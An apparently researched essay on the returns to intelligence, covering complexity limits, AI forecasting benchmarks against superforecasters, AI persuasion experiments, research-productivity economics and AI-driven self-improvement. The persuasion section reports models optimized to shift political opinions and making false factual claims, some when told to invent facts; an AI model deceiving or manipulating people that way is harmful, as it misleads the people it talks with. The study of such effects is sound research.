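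To prove that P and NP differ, someone would have to rule out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Researchers had regarded this counterpart as a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It covers only calculations built from addition and multiplication, and ordinary programs can do much more. Fortnow thinks the full problem requires techniques that AI will not find on its own, although he says in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. OpenAI's systems solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems they were given for the company's October release, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026).

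### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Even a proof that P and NP differ would reveal little about most practical work. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states that the hypothesis was a claim about the worst case. A problem can be very hard for a few strange inputs and easy for the ones that people meet in practice. In 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no tour was shorter. A method that needed 2^85,900 steps would never have finished. Real layouts have patterns that good methods exploit, and a delivery company will usually accept a route 1 per cent longer than the best one.

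Fortnow says that the new 3-SAT method will never beat the programs engineers already use, which learn from each dead end as they search. He asks what people could do if P equalled NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. If the answer is "very little", then computational hardness seldom holds people back, and a reasoner that overcame it would also gain little. Codes are an exception because their designers design them so that typical cases are hard.

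The no-free-lunch theorems for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to set a much stricter limit. Under these theorems, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a hidden list contains three digits, each 0 or 1, and the first two are both 1. If every list is equally likely, the third digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so every rule for guessing it, including one that continues the pattern, is right half the time.

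Chollet cited this result in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. One reply, in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, is that such a result matters only where all data are equally likely, which is not true of our universe. If it were, an engineer would design no better bridges than a worm would, and intelligence would bring no returns at any level. The theorem applies equally to every level below the human one, so it can't explain why returns would run out just above it.

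## Forecasting and persuasion, where human limits may be near

People are more likely to be near the best possible performance at forecasting elections than at designing bridges, because election results depend so much on chance. Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction based on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reasoned that irreducible error leaves trained people little room to improve. They considered chess different because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at.

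Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition excludes much of the existing evidence. In one set of tests, for example, AI systems tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that both predictions are a little imprecise, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

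Their November 2026 position depends less on human limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has effects, and they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. All of these claims could be right even if they lost the bet on forecasting.

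### Avoidable and unavoidable error

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Let q be the chance of the event given the available information, and p the forecaster's probability. The average score is

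q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

On the right, q(1 − q) is the irreducible error and (p − q)² is the avoidable error. If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the forecaster says 60 per cent, the average score is 0.22. Greater ability can remove only 0.01 of that, because the other 0.21 is irreducible.

Like the mechanic's 80 per cent, that minimum holds only for a given body of information, so a forecaster who finds more can beat it. Many races might all look like 70 per cent chances for the favourite until a forecaster finds local polls showing that the chance is 90 per cent in half of them and 50 per cent in the rest. That forecaster's average score is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.17, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.21.

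Researchers can observe whether an event happened but not q, so they can't calculate the minimum for real political questions. They have to infer it from how scores change as forecasters improve.

### Reaching the human level and stopping there

The table shows two imaginary histories of the best AI system's Brier score on equally difficult questions. People score 0.080 throughout.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
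|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| Levelling off | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

In year 3 both systems match people exactly, so nobody could tell from that year's results which history they were in. By year 5 both beat people, but the second does so by only 0.002, which Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call a success for their prediction.

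Levelling off near the human score wouldn't prove that people are near the minimum, either. A system that takes its probabilities from human forecasts will end up about as accurate as its sources, even if far better forecasts are possible.

### The race on ForecastBench

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks the institute poses 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Software generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, provide the human benchmark. They and the newest AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute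 adjusts scores for difficulty.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters led in October 2025 with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The superforecasters' error was 68 per cent lower than that of always forecasting 50 per cent, and GPT-4.5's was 60 per cent lower. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation has them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

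As with a language model's loss, how much that gap matters depends on the lowest achievable error, which is unknown. GPT-4.5 had nearly three times as much avoidable error as the superforecasters if that minimum was 0.07, but only a third more if it was 0.02.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.017, and the projected date was still November. Two outside entries now led the AI field. xAI gave its Grok model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. The company Cassi combined several models and asked one of them to reconsider whenever the result was far from the market price. That last step alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, a gain that would ordinarily take more than half a year.

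In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

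"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure was about 15 per cent. A small or noisy sample can produce percentages this high even when one side is better.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between their questions and today's becomes less reliable with time. It also said that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It added that AI systems could still far surpass the superforecasters, whose score is only a reference point.

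Parity came roughly four months earlier than the central projection, so progress did not visibly stall before reaching the human level. The July results do not show what happens above that level.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores came from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better. The objection is self-interested but fair, and it matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

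Copying is a more serious problem for studying returns to ability. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what copying is worth on the Brier Index, where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index |
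|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the displayed price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The test models did barely better than a coin flip when they weren't given the market price, and even with the price they did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market, and neither result was statistically significant after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

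Copying can therefore create a false plateau. Very different models that rely on the same price will get similar scores, and a researcher might conclude that ability had stopped mattering. The choice of questions adds to the effect, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. A perfect forecaster improves on the price by only 0.0004 when the price is 97 per cent and the real chance is 99, but by a hundred times as much when the price is 50 and the real chance is 70.

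The index can also change when forecasters' ability hasn't. Superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though both scores were based on the same forecasts from 2024, because newer questions in the pool were harder. A graph of the published index over time would therefore mix changes in ability with changes in the questions.

Some questions run for ten years, but most of those resolved so far had short horizons, as Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Returns to ability might be lower on long-horizon questions, because chance events accumulate over time, or higher, if people forecast them badly. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas a government planning for a war usually wants a range of outcomes and reasons for expecting them.

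### Newer human opponents

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as AI systems each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how far a team of professionals has led a team of the best AI forecasters.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
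| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from zero. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier. A team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding many weaker forecasters to the best ones made the team's forecasts worse.

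This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, but a gap near zero over two seasons is consistent with both imaginary histories. As in chess, the gap would also stay at zero if both sides improved together, for instance because the professionals consulted AI systems.

The 2026 midterm elections offered a small test of whether market prices are already as good as forecasts can be. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, on the day before the vote, superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 Senate races and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting continued; with a Republican win they would be 0.108 and 0.130. About two fifths of the smaller gap comes from Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52 per cent chance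 and the market gave him 43. Superforecasters were also more confident than the market about the Democrats in Ohio and Michigan. One good judgment about the national mood could have produced most of the lead, so the 16 races are closer to a handful of independent tests.

Some observers think AI already matches or beats the best human forecasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he withdrew that judgment in August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says AI now equals or beats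 the best humans on traditional questions. He wants to know how it does on other kinds, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. A tie is consistent with that prediction, so it is too early to call it false. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

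### Larger models and single messages

Persuasion has no correct answers to score against, so researchers have to measure how far people's opinions move. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read an AI message, a human one or nothing. Participants then rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. All but two of the models had received the same additional training, so differences between them mostly reflected size.

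A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) added only about 2.9 points, so returns to size diminish steeply. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by humans, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

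Such a curve has no ceiling, but Hackenburg and colleagues expected one for another reason. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Once they accounted for these scores, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores, which suggested that making models even larger would not make them more persuasive.

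That explanation is plausible for the smallest models, which wrote nonsense. It is weaker as a forecast, because any competent message gets full marks on the checklist, so a good argument and a brilliant one score the same. The researchers also warn that they did not assign the scores at random, so something else about larger models could explain the pattern.

### Conversation, training and prompts

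A year later, the team tested models in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who either talked with one of 19 models or joined a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than with a single message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of its effect remained.

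The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

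At the estimated rate, it would take about 160 times as much computing power to match the improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in their later training. The team trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the team sent the one with the largest predicted change. This made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

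These results separate returns to size from returns to ability, which the single-message experiment could not do. Models of the same size differed greatly in how persuasive they were, so the people in the study were not at the limit of how far they could be persuaded. But training a model to pick persuasive replies gives it a specialized skill rather than general intelligence, and the experiments don't show how much more persuasive greater general intelligence would make a model.

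Most of the gains seem to have come from putting more information into the conversation. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims did not make it more persuasive. In a separate test, a model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

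Combining the most effective methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The scale explains some of that difference, because someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that persuasion may have hard psychological limits, and that many people may not sit through a long political argument with a machine outside a paid survey.

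Neither study tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Respondents lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey, while the prediction concerns people who act against their own interests. The conversation experiments also compared AI with no persuasion, so they don't show how a trained human persuader would have done.

### What a true ceiling would look like

The clearest evidence of a ceiling in forecasting would be that accuracy stops improving from one model to the next, even though each model is clearly more capable than the last and the questions still separate good forecasters from weak ones. To test for this, researchers could first rank four models on tests that involve no forecasting, then give them all the same new questions and the same evidence, with market prices removed.

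Suppose four models, from weakest to strongest, had Brier scores of 0.120, 0.095, 0.082 and 0.081. This would suggest a ceiling, and the early improvement would show that the questions can measure differences in skill. If a fresh team of superforecasters scored 0.080 on the same questions, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If the team scored 0.110, there would still be a ceiling, but people would be well short of it. If the models instead scored 0.120, 0.100, 0.082 and 0.066, that would count against a ceiling anywhere in that range.

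The researchers should then repeat the test and let every model search for its own evidence. If the strongest model outperforms the others only in this version, the supplied evidence was the limit in the first test, and greater ability still helps by finding more evidence.

Such a test needs about 3,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.005, if the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench is based on 57 questions.

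A test of persuasion needs to give listeners something to lose. Researchers could offer people a choice between £10 and £6, and have trained human persuaders and increasingly capable models argue for taking the £6. Everyone would receive the full £10 afterwards. Suppose the human persuaders win over 20 per cent of listeners. The prediction that persuasion levels off near the human level would hold up if successive models won over 10, 19 and then 20 per cent, but would fail if the strongest model won over 45 per cent.

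## Engineering and research records

Engineers can try a design, measure it and try again, whereas chance may limit how well anyone can forecast an election. Some fields have recorded their progress for half a century or more. Research is largely thinking, so these records seem to show directly what thinking achieves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared several of these records with the amount of research behind the progress and found that a given amount of research now brings much less progress than it once did.

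### How to read a technology's history

The researcher picks an outcome that people have measured consistently, such as the yield of an acre of corn, and estimates how much research went into improving it each year. Dividing the outcome's growth rate by the research effort gives research productivity. If a field improves by 6 per cent a year with 200 researchers, and later improves at the same rate with 600, its research productivity has fallen by two thirds.

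Firms seldom publish how many people work on each technology, so Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. The OECD notes that many readers of the paper overlook this. Suppose a company's research budget rises from $100 million to $800 million while a scientist's pay rises from $50,000 to $200,000 and consumer prices double. The budget could hire 2,000 scientists at first and 4,000 later, so research effort has doubled. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would show effort quadrupling, which would halve the estimate of later research productivity.

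The blog Nintil points out that wages are a poor guide to the price of laboratory equipment, which takes a large share of research budgets in the chip industry. It adds that the paper deals with this in a separate version of the model. The wage adjustment also means that a company that pays one scientist twice the usual wage counts as employing two.

### Chips, crops, cancer and the whole economy

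Chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s. By 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The table gives the yearly change in research productivity for this and other records in the paper.

| Outcome | Period | How effort was counted | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | Spending divided by wages | −6.8% |
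| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | Seed research only | −9.9% |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | Seeds and crop protection | −6.2% |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | Seed research only | −3.4% |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | Seeds and crop protection | +1.3% |
| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | Scientific publications | −0.6% |
| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | −5.7% |
| American productivity | 1930s–2000s | Spending divided by wages | −5.1% |

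Most of the entries are negative, but the results depend heavily on how effort is counted. Research on corn seeds grew 23-fold, while research on seeds and crop protection together grew about fivefold. For cotton, including crop protection turns a decline in research productivity into a small rise. Cancer research looks nearly as productive as ever if effort is measured by publications, but the years of life saved per 100,000 people associated with each clinical trial fell from more than eight in the mid-1980s to little more than one by 2006.

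For the whole American economy, the outcome is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and other studies and finds the same general pattern.

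### The idea production function

Economists summarize such records with a formula called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication among researchers who work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same number of researchers improve a technology half as fast, in percentage terms, once its level has doubled.

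For chips, density grew by about 35 per cent a year (compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years), and effort grew by about 6.8 per cent a year. Density grew at a steady rate, so the growth in S^λ must have exactly offset the decline in A^(−β). That requires

λ × 6.8 = β × 35

and therefore λ/β = 35/6.8, or about 5. This ratio is the returns to research: how many times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of chip density. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates imply a ratio of about a third, so doubling the effort raises productivity by only about a quarter. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet research pays off far better there than in the economy at large.

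The record determines only the ratio of β to λ. Chip density would have followed the same path with no duplication of research, where λ is 1 and β is 0.19, or with a good deal of it, where λ could be 0.5 and β 0.10. But if the industry suddenly had ten times as many researchers, progress would become ten times as fast under the first pair of values and about three times as fast under the second. Someone who expects millions of copies of an AI researcher to start work at once needs to know which pair is right, and can't learn that from a history of gradual growth.

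### The missing exponent

The larger gap is that nothing in the formula stands for how able the researchers are. To include ability, let N be the number of researchers, q their average ability and μ the exponent on ability:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × q^μ × A^(−β)

The returns to intelligence depend on μ. In the chip record, the number of engineers, N, grew 18-fold. If their intelligence, q, stayed about the same, then q^μ was constant, and the record would look the same whether μ was 0.1 or 10. In that case, the record shows the effect of hiring more engineers of the usual kind and can't be used to estimate μ.

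There is no good reason to assume that μ equals λ. Duplication pushes λ below 1, but a single abler researcher does not duplicate her own work. The wage adjustment doesn't help, because it counts a well-paid scientist as several ordinary ones, which is valid only if quality and quantity are interchangeable.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The share of the labour force in research tripled in that period, mainly because far more people went to college, and the newcomers were on average less suited to research than those who would have joined anyway. People who left research for other work earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people close to choosing other work were less able than the average researcher.

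If this is right, part of the decline in research productivity comes from a fall in the quality of researchers. That part will end once the share of workers in research stops growing. Allowing for it raises the long-run growth that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85, equivalent to cutting the estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find by almost half.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ekerdt and Wu cite Danish records in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002. In a July 2026 appendix, they compare two groups of Americans whom surveys began following in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also drew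 about 43 per cent fewer citations to their early patents than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu call the patent results only suggestive, because newer inventors may have had more to learn before they could contribute.

This work still does not reveal μ, because it infers ability from earnings, in units that by definition make a researcher worth two researchers with half that ability. As with any scale anchored to an outcome, constant returns follow from the choice of unit.

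### Stars and their colleagues

A few scientists produce a large share of discoveries. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly 1/n² of the number with one, so for every 100 authors with a single paper there is about one with ten. This concentration can arise without enormous differences in ability. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate skills, such as spotting a good problem and knowing when to stop, and that a scientist's output is proportional to the product of these skills. Someone 50 per cent better at each would then publish nearly 26 times as much (1.5^8).

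Shockley's formula implies that returns to a general improvement in ability rise steeply. But the formula is only one possible explanation for the pattern. Early luck could also explain it, as it could among top earners. Myers and Tham describe a long line of research showing that some scientists are denied resources for reasons probably unrelated to their productivity. Training also matters. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) found that economists with doctorates from the top eight American schools produced 60 to 75 per cent more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American schools.

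Sudden losses of researchers give better evidence, because they change who is working in a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. A later study by Azoulay's team, covering 452 deaths, found that scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more in the star's specialty after the death. Much of this work was highly cited. The stars had apparently been discouraging rivals as well as helping co-authors, so the net loss to science was smaller than the first study suggested.

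The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombs later destroyed many of the buildings. Fabian Waldinger compared the two kinds of loss in 2016. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing star scientists was especially harmful, which is evidence that an outstanding scientist contributes more than an ordinary one, a difference that a count of researchers misses. But the study identified stars by their past achievements, so it does not show whether each further step in ability adds more or less than the one before. The project on precocious children avoids this problem by measuring ability first, but it covers individual careers and not the progress of a field.

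Most researchers work in teams, where the value of one very able member depends on the abilities of the others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) draws on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the typical field, a team's results followed something close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual strengths, which gives more weight to the weaker ones. If two members have strengths of 2 and 6, their ordinary average is 4 but their harmonic mean is 3. Raising the stronger member from 6 to 60 lifts the harmonic mean only to 3.9, while tripling both strengths lifts it to 9. So a team can show sharply diminishing returns to its best member's ability even when returns to the whole team's ability are constant.

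### The lifetime of arithmetic

Another kind of evidence comes from fields in which one part of the work has become much faster. Economists often run regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as wages varies with several factors at once. This involves inverting a table of numbers called a matrix. Jones says that inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and that his computer does it in a minute. A working life of 40 years contains about five million working minutes, so the computer is millions of times faster than a person at this task. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

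If calculation takes up a tenth of an economist's time on a research project, making it instantaneous lets the economist finish only about 11 per cent more projects a year, because choosing questions, obtaining data and persuading colleagues still take as long as before. Jones sees the same pattern in telescopes and microscopes, which vastly outperform the human eye, and in AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize, but he argues that the system has not by itself done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

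The example probably understates what computers did for economics. Computers let economists take on questions that nobody would have attempted by hand, and nobody has a good measure of how fast the field advances. If its problems were also getting harder, computers could have contributed a lot even though the field advanced at a steady pace.

A more important limitation is that fast arithmetic is a narrow skill. General intelligence helps with many parts of research at once, including choosing which regression to run. If an economist became twice as fast at everything, she would finish twice as many projects. The regression example is good evidence that returns diminish when one skill improves and the others don't. It would be evidence against large returns to general intelligence only if something else, such as waiting for data, would still hold up a researcher who was better at every mental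 task.

### How much of the decline is real?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, which multiplies it by 2^25, or about 33 million. The next doubling adds about 33 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did. If that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them adds nearly two million times as many transistors as each researcher did in the first. In a second comment, Equitable Growth asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

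Whether chip research shows diminishing returns depends on the unit chosen for the outcome, a problem discussed earlier. Percentages are appropriate if each doubling of density is worth about the same to the people who use chips, which nobody has established. The choice of unit matters much less for crops. American corn yields rose from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to about 164 in 2009, or roughly two bushels every year. Since there were at least five times as many researchers by the end, the gain per researcher fell in bushels as well as in percentages. Years of life saved are also a natural unit for medical research, and the number saved per clinical trial has declined, a result that doesn't depend on assuming exponential growth.

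Measures of research output miss some gains. A corn variety that needs less fertilizer may yield no more per acre, and a gentler cancer treatment may save no more years of life. For missed gains to explain the whole decline in research productivity for chips, total progress would have to be 18 times as fast as the measured growth in chip density, which is hard to believe. For cancer research counted by publications, productivity fell about 17 per cent over 31 years, and modest improvements in patients' comfort could outweigh that decline.

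Total factor productivity is the weakest of the outcome measures. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticize its use as a measure of innovation in an essay that includes a reply from Bloom and colleagues. Productivity falls in most recessions, even though people still know how to make the same things. The number of patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose among American firms as a whole between 1977 and 2017, though it fell among firms listed on the stock market. But patents represent different amounts of progress, and firms may be patenting smaller ideas than they used to.

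Estimates of effort are also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues put the increase in researchers per doubling of chip density at 75-fold in a January 2017 draft, then revised it to 18-fold. The larger figure would reduce the returns to research from about 5 to about 3.5. Effort rose greatly by either figure, but a forecaster who needs the ratio itself should allow for a wide margin of error.

Even a real decline in research productivity might have little to do with ideas. The formula attributes to β any slowdown that the number of researchers does not explain. If regulators demand larger drug trials, or scientists spend more time applying for grants, research productivity falls even though the next idea is no harder to find. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, report that growth in output per hour in American factories fell from about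 3.5 per cent a year between 1987 and 2007 to almost nothing between 2010 and 2022. They do not attribute this to firms making less effort to innovate. The slowdown affected both leading firms and their followers, so it is hard to blame on a few badly run companies, but rules and institutions that affect every firm could still be responsible.

### A record that would refute diminishing returns

A better record would come from laboratories where the number of researchers and the budget stayed constant while the researchers' ability rose. Suppose 40 battery laboratories each have 100 researchers and the same fixed budget, and all improve their batteries by 4 per cent a year. Half then receive a more capable AI system every two years, and each new system scores higher than the last by the same amount on a test unrelated to batteries. The budget includes the cost of running the AI. The other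 half keep the old system, and their progress slows by a fifth every two years because the problems are getting harder.

| Yearly progress | At the start | After first upgrade | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories without upgrades | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| With upgrades, if returns rise | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| With upgrades, if returns are constant | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
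| With upgrades, if returns diminish | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

With constant returns, each upgrade adds a quarter of the pace that the other laboratories manage at that time, so the upgraded laboratories are 1.25, 1.5 and then 1.75 times as fast as the others. Their pace still falls from 4.0 to 3.6 per cent, and someone without the comparison group would wrongly conclude that ability was bringing diminishing returns. In the last row, the upgraded laboratories are 1.25, 1.4 and then 1.45 times as fast, so each upgrade adds less than the one before.

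Steady progress with constant effort would be strong evidence against diminishing returns, because each gain in ability is applied to harder problems than the last. The comparison is slightly biased against the upgraded laboratories, because they advance faster and so reach the harder problems sooner.

Mathematics in 2026 came closest to providing such a record. The number of mathematicians hardly changed, AI systems became much more capable, and several long-standing problems were solved within months of one another. But developers were also spending far more on computing power, so effort did not stay constant, and famous theorems differ too much to count as equal units of progress.

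## AI systems that improve AI systems

AI systems can do AI research themselves, whereas a better battery does not make anyone better at designing batteries. *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, describes a feedback loop like the one Good imagined, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors. The institute adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

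Forecasts depend on this case more than on any other. In medicine or engineering, the returns to intelligence determine how much a more capable system achieves. In AI research, they also determine how capable its successor will be, so small differences in returns compound over generations. If returns are high enough, AI systems could far exceed human ability within a few years, even without more chips or staff. Otherwise, the gains from each generation could shrink until progress again depends on how much developers spend.

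### Reinvested thinking

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind reinvests when it uses the results of its thinking to obtain more computing power or better algorithms, which allow it to do more thinking.

Yudkowsky argued partly from human history. Brains have hardly changed for thousands of years, yet technology has grown roughly exponentially, so researchers whose minds improved along with their tools should make even faster progress. But the number of researchers has also grown enormously, which explains part of the past growth. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the question, and he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which past observations would contradict it.

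The computer scientist Edward Felten suggested one such curve in 2018, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Felten then supposed that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to that logarithm. By time T it would reach roughly T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth, so there would be no explosion.

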